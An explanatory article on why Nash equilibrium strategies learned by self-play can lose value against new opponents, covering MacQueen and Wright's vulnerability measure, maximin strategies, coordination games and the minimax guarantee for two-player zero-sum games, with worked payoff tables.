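# Vulnerability of equilibrium strategies: why a Nash equilibrium strategy can lose its value against new opponents

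## Games, Nash equilibrium and self-play

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Driving is an example. A person who learned to drive in Britain keeps left, a person who learned in France keeps right, and each habit works at home. If the two drive toward each other on a narrow lane and each keeps to the side they learned, they crash. Each had learned the best side to use given what other drivers at home did, but that side was no longer the best one against a driver from the other country.

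Game theorists call each country's habit a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Economists use the idea to predict behaviour, and computer scientists use it as a target for programs that play games such as poker. Both groups care how much of the equilibrium payoff a player can still count on against new opponents. The player keeps all of it in some games but can lose all of it in others, such as the driving game.

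### Reading a payoff table

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of pure strategies and a payoff function. A pure strategy is a complete plan that involves no random choices. In a one-move game it is a single action, while in poker it specifies what the player will do with every possible hand at every point in the betting. A player's payoff function assigns a number to each combination of strategies, and higher numbers are better for that player.

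A table can show all of this for a game with two players and a few options. The table below uses the payoffs from a small example in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023), but labels the options as sides of the road instead of a and b.

| | Column keeps left | Column keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
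| **Row keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

One player, Row, chooses a row, and the other, Column, chooses a column. Neither sees the other's choice first. In each cell, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. If Row keeps left and Column keeps right, the outcome is the top right cell and both get 0. A strategy profile lists one strategy for every player, such as "Row left, Column right", so each cell corresponds to one profile of pure strategies.

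Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's pure strategies. The expected payoff is then an average: multiply the payoff in each cell by the probability that play lands there, and add up the results. If Row keeps left with probability p, Column keeps left with probability q, and the two randomise independently, each of them expects

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

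The first term is for both players keeping left, and the second is for both keeping right. The payoff in the other two cells is zero. When both players keep left three times out of four, each has an expected payoff of 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' given strategies. In the driving table, if Column keeps left with probability q, Row's expected payoff is q for keeping left and 1 − q for keeping right. Row's best response is left when q is above one half and right when q is below it. When q is exactly one half, left and right give Row the same expected payoff, so any strategy, including any mixture, is a best response.

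In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies of all the others. In symbols, write s for a profile, sᵢ for player i's strategy in it, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's strategies and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ′,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ).

The driving game has three Nash equilibria: both players keep left, both keep right, or both toss a fair coin to choose a side. In the coin-tossing equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is only one half, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because both sides of the road give the same expected payoff against a coin-tosser.

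*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), a two-page note, introduced the definition. One strategy profile "counters" another if each strategy in it is a best response to the other profile, and an equilibrium point is a profile that counters itself. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium point if players may randomise.

A year later, Nash (1951) gave a simpler proof in *Non-Cooperative Games*. He defined a rule that adjusts any profile by adding weight to each pure strategy that would give its player a higher payoff than the player's current mixture, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. In that profile, the payoff of each player's mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in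 it, so at least one of those strategies does no better than the mixture and gets no extra weight. If any of the player's other pure strategies did get extra weight, rescaling would lower the probability of that one, and the profile would change. So no pure strategy gets extra weight, which means no player can gain by switching.

The proof establishes that an equilibrium exists but does not select one when there are several, and the choice can matter a good deal. Nash noted in 1950 that all equilibria give the same expected payoffs in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but not necessarily in other games. In the driving game, the three equilibria give each player expected payoffs of 1, 1 and one half.

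Computing an exact equilibrium is also generally intractable in complex games, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Researchers therefore often work with an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, a profile in which no player can gain more than a small amount epsilon by changing strategy alone. Suppose Column always keeps left and Row keeps left nine times out of ten. Row expects 0.9 and could gain 0.1 by always keeping left, while Column cannot gain by changing, so the profile is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with epsilon equal to 0.1.

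In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than epsilon by switching strategy alone, but the payoffs can still be far from those of an exact equilibrium. Suppose two people can each invest or hold. If both invest, each gets 100. If only one invests, that person gets 0.01, and anyone who holds gets 0. Investing is always better, so the only exact equilibrium is for both to invest. But if both hold, each gets 0 and could gain only 0.01 by switching alone, so holding is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for an epsilon of 0.01.

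### What the equilibrium condition leaves open

To check that "both keep left" is an equilibrium, Row compares its two payoffs in the left-hand column of the driving table, 1 for staying left and 0 for moving right. Row ignores the right-hand column because Column is not choosing it. Likewise, Column compares its payoffs in the top row and ignores the bottom row.

The equilibrium check doesn't cover what happens to Row when the opponent changes. Row keeps the same strategy, so play stays in the top row, but it may move to the right-hand cell, where Row gets 0. The definition of equilibrium doesn't limit how bad that cell can be. If Row's 0 there became −1,000 and every other number stayed the same, Row's comparison in the left-hand column and Column's comparison in the top row would not change. Both drivers keeping left would still be an equilibrium and would still give Row 1, but Row would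 get −1,000 against a driver who keeps right.

The Nash condition compares a player's own options while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. It applies to one change at a time, so in a game with three or more players it does not cover two opponents changing together. MacQueen and Wright point out that a player can miss the equilibrium payoff even when the new opponents play equilibrium strategies of their own. The French driver on the lane is such an opponent, since keeping right is half of the equilibrium in which both drivers keep right.

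How much this matters depends on how the players' interests relate. In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same number whatever happens. For example, a chess game scored with one point for a win and half a point each for a draw always totals one. If the constant is zero, as when two people play poker for each other's money, the game is zero-sum. In a two-player constant-sum game, any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. In a general-sum game, the total can vary. The payoffs in each cell of the driving table, for instance, add up to either 2 or 0.

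The driving game is also a coordination game, which means it has several equilibria and the players do well only if they choose the same one. Row and Column have no conflict, because their payoffs are equal in every cell and both are happy with either side. They can still end up with nothing if they choose different sides.

### Self-play

New opponents are a practical concern because computer programs often learn against different opponents from those they later face. In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, improves its behaviour through trial and reward. In a game, the rewards are payoffs, and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is its strategy. The agent needs an opponent, and a common choice is the agent itself. Zhang and colleagues define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself.

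The simplest form of self-play is a loop. The agent starts with an initial strategy, often a random one. Copies of this strategy play every role in many rounds of a simulated game. The learning algorithm then adjusts the strategy, making choices that led to good results more likely and those that led to bad results less likely. Copies of the adjusted strategy play the next batch of rounds, and the loop repeats until the strategy stops improving or the allotted computation runs out.

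More elaborate versions of self-play keep a store of strategies. In Zhang and colleagues' general scheme, each round trains a new strategy against opponents drawn from the store, then adds the new strategy to the store. The algorithm then measures how the stored strategies perform against one another and uses the results to choose opponents for later rounds.

Self-play is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Given a simulator, an agent can generate as many games as computing time allows, with no human opponents to recruit or pay. MacQueen and Wright also list poker, Go, chess, StarCraft, Diplomacy and Stratego among the games in which self-play has produced notable successes. Many of these programs did well against people they had never trained with, and any account of self-play's weaknesses has to be consistent with that.

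The drawback is that the agent learns only about opponents like itself. In the driving game, suppose the initial strategy keeps left 51% of the time. Against a copy, keeping left has an expected payoff of 0.51 and keeping right 0.49, so the algorithm makes the agent slightly more likely to keep left. The copy uses the same strategy, so it changes too, and keeping left has a larger advantage in the next batch. After enough rounds, the agent always keeps left and always gets a payoff of 1. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, and the agent has nothing more to learn from playing its copy.

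The agent has never played with a driver who reliably keeps right. Longer training only adds games with a partner who keeps left. Training with past versions does not help in this case either, because every one of them kept left at least 51% of the time. If the agent had started out keeping left 49% of the time, the same algorithm would have produced an agent that always keeps right, with the same perfect score.

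When two players have strictly opposed interests, training against copies of itself does a player no lasting harm if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium. This result rests on John von Neumann's work from 1928. It does not extend to coordination games, where a player can reach an equilibrium with its copies and still do badly with a new partner.

### Cross-play, and an older worry

Researchers can look for the problem by pairing agents from separate training runs, which is called cross-play. They run the same algorithm several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's chance events. Then they compare each pair's score with what each agent earned when playing with copies of itself.

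If four runs of the driving game end with two agents driving on the left and two on the right, every agent scores 1 with its own copy. Pairing each agent with those from the other runs gives twelve pairings, counting the two seat orders separately. Four of these match and score 1, and eight collide and score 0. The average is one third, which can't be seen from the self-play scores alone.

Cross-play is a fairly easy test, however, because the new partner still comes from the same algorithm and simulator. A low score is good evidence that the runs settled on incompatible choices, but a high score does not show how well the agent would do with a person or a program of a different design.

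In a 2023 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, MacQueen and Wright named this loss vulnerability. A player's vulnerability is its payoff in a given profile minus the lowest payoff it can get if it keeps its strategy while the others play anything in a stated set. MacQueen and Wright did not claim to have discovered the problem, and they cite work from 2012 and 2017 on learning strategies that hold up against new agents.

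A version of this already appears in Nash's 1951 paper. He called a game solvable only if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from any other equilibrium still gives an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games always meet this condition. Nash labelled one of his examples "unsolvable" because it does not. It is a matching game much like the driving table, except that each player loses 10 if their choices don't match. He gave the same label to another small game with several equilibria, adding that empirical tests showed a tendency toward one of them. He did not report who the players in those tests were or whether they had met before.

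## What vulnerability measures, worked in coordination games

Nash's label "unsolvable" does not distinguish a game in which a mismatch costs each player 10 from one, like the driving game, in which they only miss out on a payoff of 1. Vulnerability does, because it is an amount. MacQueen and Wright define it for player i as

Vulᵢ(s, S′) = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ),

where the minimum is over all s′₋ᵢ in S′.

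Here s is the original strategy profile, for example the one a group of agents reached in training, and uᵢ is again player i's expected payoff. The new opponents' strategies are s′₋ᵢ, one for each player other than i, and S′ is the set of combinations they might play. Player i's own strategy, sᵢ, is the same in both terms. The minimum is player i's payoff against the worst combination in S′, so vulnerability is the most that player i can lose by facing a combination from S′ instead of the original opponents' strategies.

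The definition describes a player who does not adapt. MacQueen and Wright mainly have in mind an agent that stops learning before it meets its new opponents. They add that vulnerability is also informative about an agent that keeps learning, because it still plays its first games with the old strategy, and those games matter a lot where mistakes are dangerous.

Anyone who uses the measure has to choose S′. If S′ contains every strategy, vulnerability covers all possible opponents, including those trying to harm the player. When the opponents also come from self-play, MacQueen and Wright suggest limiting S′ to the strategies that self-play can produce. Narrowing S′ can lower a player's vulnerability but never raise it. If S′ includes the original opponents' strategies, vulnerability is at least zero. Otherwise it can be negative, which means every opponent in S′ is better for the player than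 the original ones.

MacQueen and Wright also assume that the new opponents randomise independently. The assumption makes no difference when S′ contains every strategy, because an average of payoffs is never lower than the lowest of them, so some combination of pure strategies always does the most damage. With a smaller S′, opponents who could coordinate might do more harm than the formula allows for.

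### The driving game and the stag hunt

In one equilibrium of the driving game, both players keep left and Row's payoff is 1. If S′ contains every strategy, a new partner may keep left with any probability q. Row's expected payoff from keeping left is then q, which is lowest when q is 0, so Row's vulnerability is 1 − 0 = 1, the whole of the equilibrium payoff.

The French driver is enough to cause this loss. If S′ contains only "always left" and "always right", the two strategies that self-play would normally produce, Row's vulnerability is still 1. It falls only if Row knows more about the partner. For example, if Row knows that every possible partner keeps left at least 90% of the time, the vulnerability is 0.1.

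A Row who tosses a coin gets one half against any partner, so the coin-tossing equilibrium has a vulnerability of 0. Its payoff is also only half that of the other two equilibria. If Row keeps left with probability p, where p is at least one half, Row gets p from a partner who keeps left and 1 − p from one who keeps right. Row's vulnerability is the difference, 2p − 1. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts this vulnerability from 0.8 to 0.6, but it also cuts the payoff with a partner who keeps left from 0.9 to 0.8.

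In the stag hunt, another coordination game, one of the two pure equilibria is safe. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both hunters.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, because a hunter who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, because a hunter who switched to stag would get 0 instead of 2. In the stag equilibrium, a new partner who hunts hare lowers a hunter's payoff from 4 to 0, so each hunter's vulnerability is 4 − 0 = 4. In the hare equilibrium, a new partner who hunts stag raises a hunter's payoff from 2 to 3. The worst payoff is still 2, so the vulnerability is 0.

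### How much of the loss a player could have avoided

A vulnerability of 4 makes the stag strategy look worse than it is, because no strategy guarantees a payoff of 4. A fairer benchmark is the maximin value, the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. It is the highest of the worst expected payoffs across all the player's strategies, including mixed ones.

In the driving game, if Row keeps left with probability p, Row's worst payoff is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This is highest when p is one half, so the maximin value is one half. In the stag hunt, a hunter who chooses stag with probability p gets 3 + p if the partner hunts stag and 2 − 2p if the partner hunts hare. The second payoff is always smaller, and it is highest when p is 0, so the maximin value is 2, which the hunter secures by hunting hare.

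The maximin value splits an equilibrium strategy's vulnerability into two parts. The split is simple arithmetic on MacQueen and Wright's definition, not a result from their paper. Let S′ contain every strategy, and write V for player i's maximin value and w for the worst payoff of the equilibrium strategy sᵢ. Then

uᵢ(s) − w = (uᵢ(s) − V) + (V − w).

The first bracket is the part of the equilibrium payoff that no strategy could have guaranteed. The second is the loss that a safer strategy would have avoided.

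Neither bracket can be negative at a Nash equilibrium. The second cannot be negative because V is the highest of the worst payoffs of all the player's strategies, and w is one of those worst payoffs. The first cannot be negative because player i could switch to a maximin strategy, which guarantees at least V against any opponents. Nobody can gain by switching alone from an equilibrium, so the equilibrium payoff must also be at least V. Only the argument for the first bracket needs the equilibrium condition. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, that bracket could fall below zero, but by no more than epsilon.

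The table applies the split to both games. The last row shows the stag hunt's third equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 8/3.

| Equilibrium | Payoff | Maximin value | Worst payoff | Loss no strategy could prevent | Avoidable loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving: both keep left | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Driving: both toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
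| Stag hunt: both hunt stag | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag hunt: both hunt hare | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: both mix | 8/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Switching strategies to remove the avoidable loss against one partner usually means doing worse against another. A hunter who switches from stag to hare gains 2 with a partner who hunts hare, but loses 1 with a partner who hunts stag.

### A game in which safety is free

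In some games, a player loses nothing by choosing the safer strategy, even against the original opponent. Tennenholtz (2002) discusses an example in *Competitive Safety Analysis* that he credits to Aumann's *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985).

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option half the time. Against that mixture, Top gives Row 2 or 4 with equal probability, and Bottom gives 6 or 0. Both average 3, so Row cannot gain by switching. Column's two options also average 3.

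Row can secure the same expected payoff of 3 against any opponent by choosing Top with probability 3/4. If Column plays Left, Row expects 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and if Column plays Right, Row expects 3 + 0 = 3. The equilibrium strategy, which plays Top and Bottom with equal probability, is less reliable because Row expects 4 if Column plays Left but only 2 if Column plays Right.

Row's equilibrium payoff and maximin value are both 3, while the worst payoff of the equilibrium strategy is 2. The vulnerability is therefore 1, and Row can avoid all of it by playing the safe mixture, which also earns 3 against the original opponent. If Row plays the equilibrium strategy, Column gets 3 from either Left or Right, so Column might choose Right for no particular reason and inflict the full loss on Row.

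Tennenholtz proved that the match between the two payoffs holds more generally. His theorem covers games with two players and two options each, where neither of a player's options is always at least as good as the other and the two never tie against the same choice by the opponent. If a player's maximin strategy in such a game mixes both options, it guarantees exactly what the player gets in a mixed equilibrium.

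Tennenholtz's proof is algebraic, but the result also follows from a shorter argument. A maximin strategy that mixes both options earns the same amount, c, whatever the opponent does, as with the two 3s above. In a mixed equilibrium, the opponent's mixture makes both of the player's options worth the same amount, v, so any strategy earns v against it. The maximin strategy therefore earns both c and v against the opponent's equilibrium mixture, so c and v are equal.

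Tennenholtz wanted this result for software design, where a designer would like a guarantee for an agent that holds even if other people's programs are irrational or faulty. In one of his examples, two users each send a message over one of two lines, and a line is worth half as much to each of them if they share it. Suppose the fast line is worth 30 and the slow line 20. In the mixed equilibrium, each user picks the fast line 80% of the time and earns 18 on average, but that strategy averages only 16 if the other user always picks the fast line. Picking the fast line 40% of the time averages 18 whatever the other user does.

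The theorem matches the guarantee to only one equilibrium, which may be the one with the lowest payoffs. The same game has two other equilibria, in which the users take different lines and get 30 and 20, both more than 18. In the driving game, the guarantee is the coin-tosser's one half. The theorem does not apply to the stag hunt, where the maximin strategy is to hunt hare every time. That secures 2, while the mixed equilibrium gives 8/3. Pruzhansky (2013), in *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games*, reports a similar match in games with more than two options, under fairly general conditions, when the equilibrium gives every pure strategy some probability.

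When no strategy guarantees a player's full equilibrium payoff, Tennenholtz calls a strategy C-competitive if it guarantees at least 1/C of that payoff. Hunting hare is 2-competitive relative to the stag equilibrium because it guarantees a payoff of 2, half of the equilibrium's 4. In a version of the message game with many users, he found a strategy that guarantees 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff. In a standard auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the guaranteed share was 1/e, or about 37%.

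This ratio compares the equilibrium payoff with a guaranteed payoff, so it reflects only the loss that no strategy could prevent and leaves out how badly the equilibrium strategy itself might do. Unlike vulnerability, it also changes when the same amount is added to every payoff. If every payoff in the stag hunt were 100 higher, the vulnerability of hunting stag would still be 4, but the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.02.

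### Harsanyi and Aumann on the safer strategy

Game theorists call games like Aumann's unprofitable. *Learning in unprofitable games* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 2025) defines these as games where no player's equilibrium payoff exceeds their maximin value. An equilibrium payoff can't be lower than the maximin value either, so the two are equal, and any vulnerability at an equilibrium is avoidable.

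An earlier example appears in Aumann and Maschler (1972), *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, a paper mostly about zero-sum games. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives a game that he describes as strategically equivalent to theirs:

| | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **a** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **b** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, Row plays action a with probability 3/4 and Column plays action a with probability 1/2. Row's expected payoff is 3 and Column's is 4, and each could guarantee the same amount with a maximin strategy. With their equilibrium strategies, Row can earn as little as 2 and Column as little as 3, so each has an avoidable loss of 1. Aumann's 1985 game is not a rescaled copy of this one, because rescaling payoffs leaves the equilibrium probabilities unchanged and Row's probabilities differ between the two games.

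John Harsanyi had already argued that players in unprofitable games should use their maximin strategies. His *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* (1966) set out to give every game a definite solution, and according to Ismail the maximin recommendation was one of his postulates. Ismail reports that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but thought maximin strategies seemed preferable. By 1985 Aumann was firmer and agreed with Harsanyi. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, quote him as finding it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" in such a game.

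The best argument against maximin strategies is that players who know the other is using one have a reason to switch. In Aumann's 1985 game, Column's maximin strategy is to play Left a quarter of the time. If Row knew this, Row would expect 3.5 from always playing Top, compared with 3 from the maximin strategy. Column has an even stronger incentive to switch, since always playing Left against Row's maximin strategy would earn 4.5. If a theory recommends a strategy to every player and everyone knows the recommendations, at least one player will have a reason to deviate unless the strategies form an equilibrium.

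That is a good objection to recommending maximin to both players, but it has less force for one player who faces a stranger, because the temptation depends on knowing the stranger's probabilities. In 1987 Aumann made the related point that equilibrium play makes sense if each player for some reason knows which strategies the others are using. Without that knowledge, each player keeps to the equilibrium only because the other is expected to, which many people would call circular. Vulnerability is about players who lack that knowledge, and for them Harsanyi's advice seems right in a game where playing safe doesn't lower the expected payoff below the equilibrium's.

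In unprofitable games, people do not reliably play either the equilibrium or the maximin strategy. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two such games in the laboratory and found that neither strategy accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. In the three-option games that Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer analysed, neither the pure equilibrium strategy nor the pure maximin strategy was a stable end point of the learning processes they studied.

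Hargreaves Heap and Seven go further than the older debate by showing that in some games two maximin players both do strictly better than they would in any Nash equilibrium. This requires at least two options for one player and three for the other, but it still holds after small changes to the payoffs. They also list practical advantages of maximin. Players need to know only their own payoffs to compute it, and two players who pick different maximin strategies still get at least their maximin values. Two players who pick strategies from different equilibria may get less. For example, a driver who keeps left and meets one who keeps right gets 0 instead of one half.

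### Regret and exploitability

Researchers who train agents more often report two other quantities, regret and exploitability, and both can be zero when vulnerability is high. A player's regret is how much more it could have earned with a different strategy against the same opponents. Exploitability, in its most common form, is the sum of the most each player could gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. It is zero at every Nash equilibrium.

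Row's regret compares payoffs within a column of the driving table, as the equilibrium check does, while Row's vulnerability compares payoffs within a row.

| Profile in the driving game | Row's regret | Exploitability | Row's vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row keeps left, Column keeps right | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row of this table, regret and exploitability are both zero, but Row could lose its entire payoff with a new partner, so zero exploitability does not mean that a strategy is safe. In the last row, Row's vulnerability is zero because Row already gets the lowest possible payoff, so a strategy with zero vulnerability can still be doing badly.

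The word "exploitability" has a second use, which causes some confusion. In work on two-player zero-sum games such as poker, it often means how far a single strategy's worst payoff falls below what the player could have secured, which is the avoidable loss from the split above. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that the equilibrium strategies of a two-player zero-sum game are exactly its maximin strategies, so an equilibrium strategy in those games has no avoidable loss. In the driving game, however, "always keep left" has an avoidable loss of one half, even though it belongs to a profile with an exploitability of zero in the first sense.

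### Low vulnerability and low payoffs

A player can always reduce its vulnerability to zero if it has an option with the same small payoff whatever happens. Suppose the hunters could also stay at home for a payoff of 0. Staying at home would have a vulnerability of 0 and hunting stag a vulnerability of 4, even though hunting stag never has a lower payoff than staying at home and has a higher one whenever the partner hunts stag.

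Subtracting vulnerability from the original payoff removes this problem, because the result is the worst payoff. It is 0 for staying at home, 0 for hunting stag and 2 for hunting hare. But the worst payoff doesn't reflect how likely the worst opponent is. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns 4q and hunting hare earns 2 + q, so stag is better whenever q is above two thirds. A hunter with good reason to expect a probability that high should accept the vulnerability, though it takes experiments to find out how often real people choose stag. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, likewise concluded that the choice between maximin and equilibrium depends on what the players want, and that doing better than maximin takes restraint and cooperation.

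### Opponents who would have to hurt themselves

Another objection is that players may never meet the worst opponent, because it would have to harm itself. Ismail's 2014 paper shows how much difference such an opponent can make by adding a third option, "trick", for each player in the game equivalent to Aumann and Maschler's. A player who chooses trick always gets 0, and a player who chooses a or b against trick gets slightly less than 0, say −0.1.

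The old equilibrium survives because Column would get 0 instead of 4 by switching to trick, so Row still expects 3 from it. But Row's equilibrium strategy can now earn as little as −0.1, which raises its vulnerability from 1 to 3.1. The maximin value drops from 3 to 0, and Row's safest strategy is now trick.

MacQueen and Wright's definition has an answer to this, which is to leave such opponents out of S′. The difficulty is deciding which ones. Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, proposes a rule under which players do not harm themselves in order to harm others. He imagines that the players have a non-binding agreement to play some profile, and he counts only departures from it that would be profitable for the player who makes them. He illustrates the rule with a game in which each player has three options:

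| | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Row plays X** | 100, 100 | 100, 105 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Y** | 105, 100 | 95, 95 | 0, 210 |
| **Row plays Z** | 0, 0 | 210, 0 | 5, 5 |

Suppose the players agree that both will play X. If S′ contains every strategy, Row's vulnerability is 100, because Column could play Z. But Z would also cut Column's payoff from 100 to 0. Column's only profitable pure switch is to Y, which raises Column's payoff to 105 and leaves Row's at 100. If only that switch counts, Row's vulnerability is 0. If the players instead agree that both will play Y, Row's vulnerability under the same rule is 95, because Column could profit by switching to Z, which would cut Row's payoff from 95 to 0.

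Ismail's rule makes sense for a partner who knows about the agreement and is deciding whether to keep it, but it understates vulnerability to a stranger. No player can profit by switching alone from a Nash equilibrium, so the rule gives every Nash equilibrium a vulnerability of zero. That includes the one in which both drivers keep left, even though the French driver never agreed to keep left and keeps right.

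MacQueen and Wright's narrower choice of S′, the strategies that self-play can produce, suits that situation better because it includes the French driver. But it may also include the opponent who plays trick. Both players choosing trick is also a Nash equilibrium, as Ismail notes, so a separate run of self-play could settle there. A cautious opponent might also choose trick, since it is now the maximin strategy. It would be giving up a payoff of 4 only if it knew that Row was playing the old equilibrium, which a stranger cannot know.

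## Why the guarantee holds for two opposed players and fails beyond them

In a two-player game where the players' interests are strictly opposed, a Nash equilibrium strategy earns at least its equilibrium payoff on average against any opponent. The strategy is therefore not vulnerable even if S′ contains every possible opponent.

A small change to the driving game gives an example. Row still gets 1 for choosing the same side as Column and 0 otherwise, but Column now gets 1 when the sides differ. Row could be a goalkeeper choosing which way to dive, and Column a player taking a penalty kick.

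| | Column kicks left | Column kicks right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row dives left** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row dives right** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. No cell is an equilibrium, because the player with 0 would do better by switching. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each side half the time, which gives each of them an expected payoff of 1/2.

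Row's maximin value is still one half, because only Column's payoffs differ from those in the driving game. Column wanted to match Row in that game, so an equilibrium could give Row 1, twice what Row could guarantee. Here the equilibrium gives Row exactly the guaranteed one half, because Column wants to avoid Row.

### Von Neumann's minimax theorem

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that this is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. It holds for any other constant sum too, since adding the same number to all of a player's payoffs changes nothing that matters to the players. Write x for Row's strategy, y for Column's and u(x, y) for Row's expected payoff. The theorem is

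max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

On the left, Row chooses its probabilities first, and Column responds with whatever is worst for Row. On the right, Column chooses first and Row responds. Knowing Column's strategy can't hurt Row, so the right-hand side is never smaller than the left. Von Neumann showed that the two sides are equal if both players may randomise, and game theorists call the shared number the value of the game. A goalkeeper would get 0 by committing first and 1 by waiting if neither player could randomise, but gets one half either way when both can.

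Von Neumann's proof came more than twenty years before Nash's, but the theorem follows quickly from Nash's result that an equilibrium always exists. Suppose an equilibrium gives Row a payoff of v. Column cannot gain by switching alone, and Row loses only what Column gains, so Row's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least v. Row can't gain by switching alone either, so Column's equilibrium strategy holds Row to at most v. Therefore v is the most Row can guarantee, which means that every equilibrium strategy is a maximin strategy and all equilibria give Row the same payoff.

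In a game such as two-player poker, one seat may be better than the other. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) explain in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* that if the players alternate seats, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in both will at least tie on average.

### The proof for approximate equilibria

Programs usually compute approximate equilibria, but the guarantee is still useful because a small error can't cause a large loss. In a two-player constant-sum game, a strategy from an epsilon-Nash equilibrium has a vulnerability of at most epsilon.

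Let the payoffs always add up to c, let (s₁, s₂) be the epsilon-Nash equilibrium, and suppose a new opponent plays s₂′ in place of s₂. Row's loss is

u₁(s₁, s₂) − u₁(s₁, s₂′)
= (c − u₂(s₁, s₂)) − (c − u₂(s₁, s₂′))
= u₂(s₁, s₂′) − u₂(s₁, s₂)
≤ ε.

The second line replaces each of Row's payoffs with c minus Column's, which requires the constant sum. The third line is Column's gain from switching from s₂ to s₂′ while Row's strategy stays fixed, and in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium this gain is at most epsilon. The argument holds for every s₂′, including the worst one for Row. MacQueen and Wright state the result in an appendix and call the proof immediate.

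Suppose the goalkeeper dives left 55% of the time and the kicker still chooses each side half the time. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5. The goalkeeper can't gain by switching, but the kicker could score 55% of the time by always kicking right, so epsilon is 0.05. A new opponent who always kicks right cuts the goalkeeper's payoff from 0.5 to 0.45, a loss of exactly epsilon.

When the players' interests are opposed, any switch by Column that hurts Row helps Column, and at an equilibrium Column has no switch that helps. This reasoning fails in the driving game, where both players lose 1 if Column switches from left to right.

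When Row plays an ε-Nash strategy, its equilibrium payoff may be up to ε below the value of the game, since Row might have passed up a gain of that size. A new opponent can lower the payoff by at most another ε, so Row's worst payoff is at least the value minus 2ε.

The guarantee has limits even for two opposed players. It concerns average payoffs, so a poker player using an equilibrium strategy can still lose on a given night. An equilibrium strategy also may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. And the guarantee covers only strategies that are close to an equilibrium. Some Go programs trained by self-play have lost repeatedly to opponents trained to beat them, so by the theorem they were not close to an equilibrium.

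### Why separate training runs are compatible

A two-player constant-sum game can have many equilibria, but a player doesn't need to know which one the opponent's strategy comes from. Suppose one self-play run ends at the equilibrium (x, y) and another at (x′, y′). If Row plays x against y′, then x guarantees Row at least the game's value v, and y′ holds Row to at most v, so Row gets exactly v. Row can't do better against y′, and Column can't push Row lower against x, so (x, y′) is also an equilibrium.

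This is the interchangeability that Nash required of a solvable game. In cross-play, agents from separate runs therefore score the same as they did in self-play, provided each run reached an exact equilibrium. If each run reached an ε-Nash equilibrium, Row's payoff in the new pairing is within 2ε of the value, and neither player could gain more than 4ε by switching strategies. The French driver's problem can't arise, because the players have no convention to disagree about.

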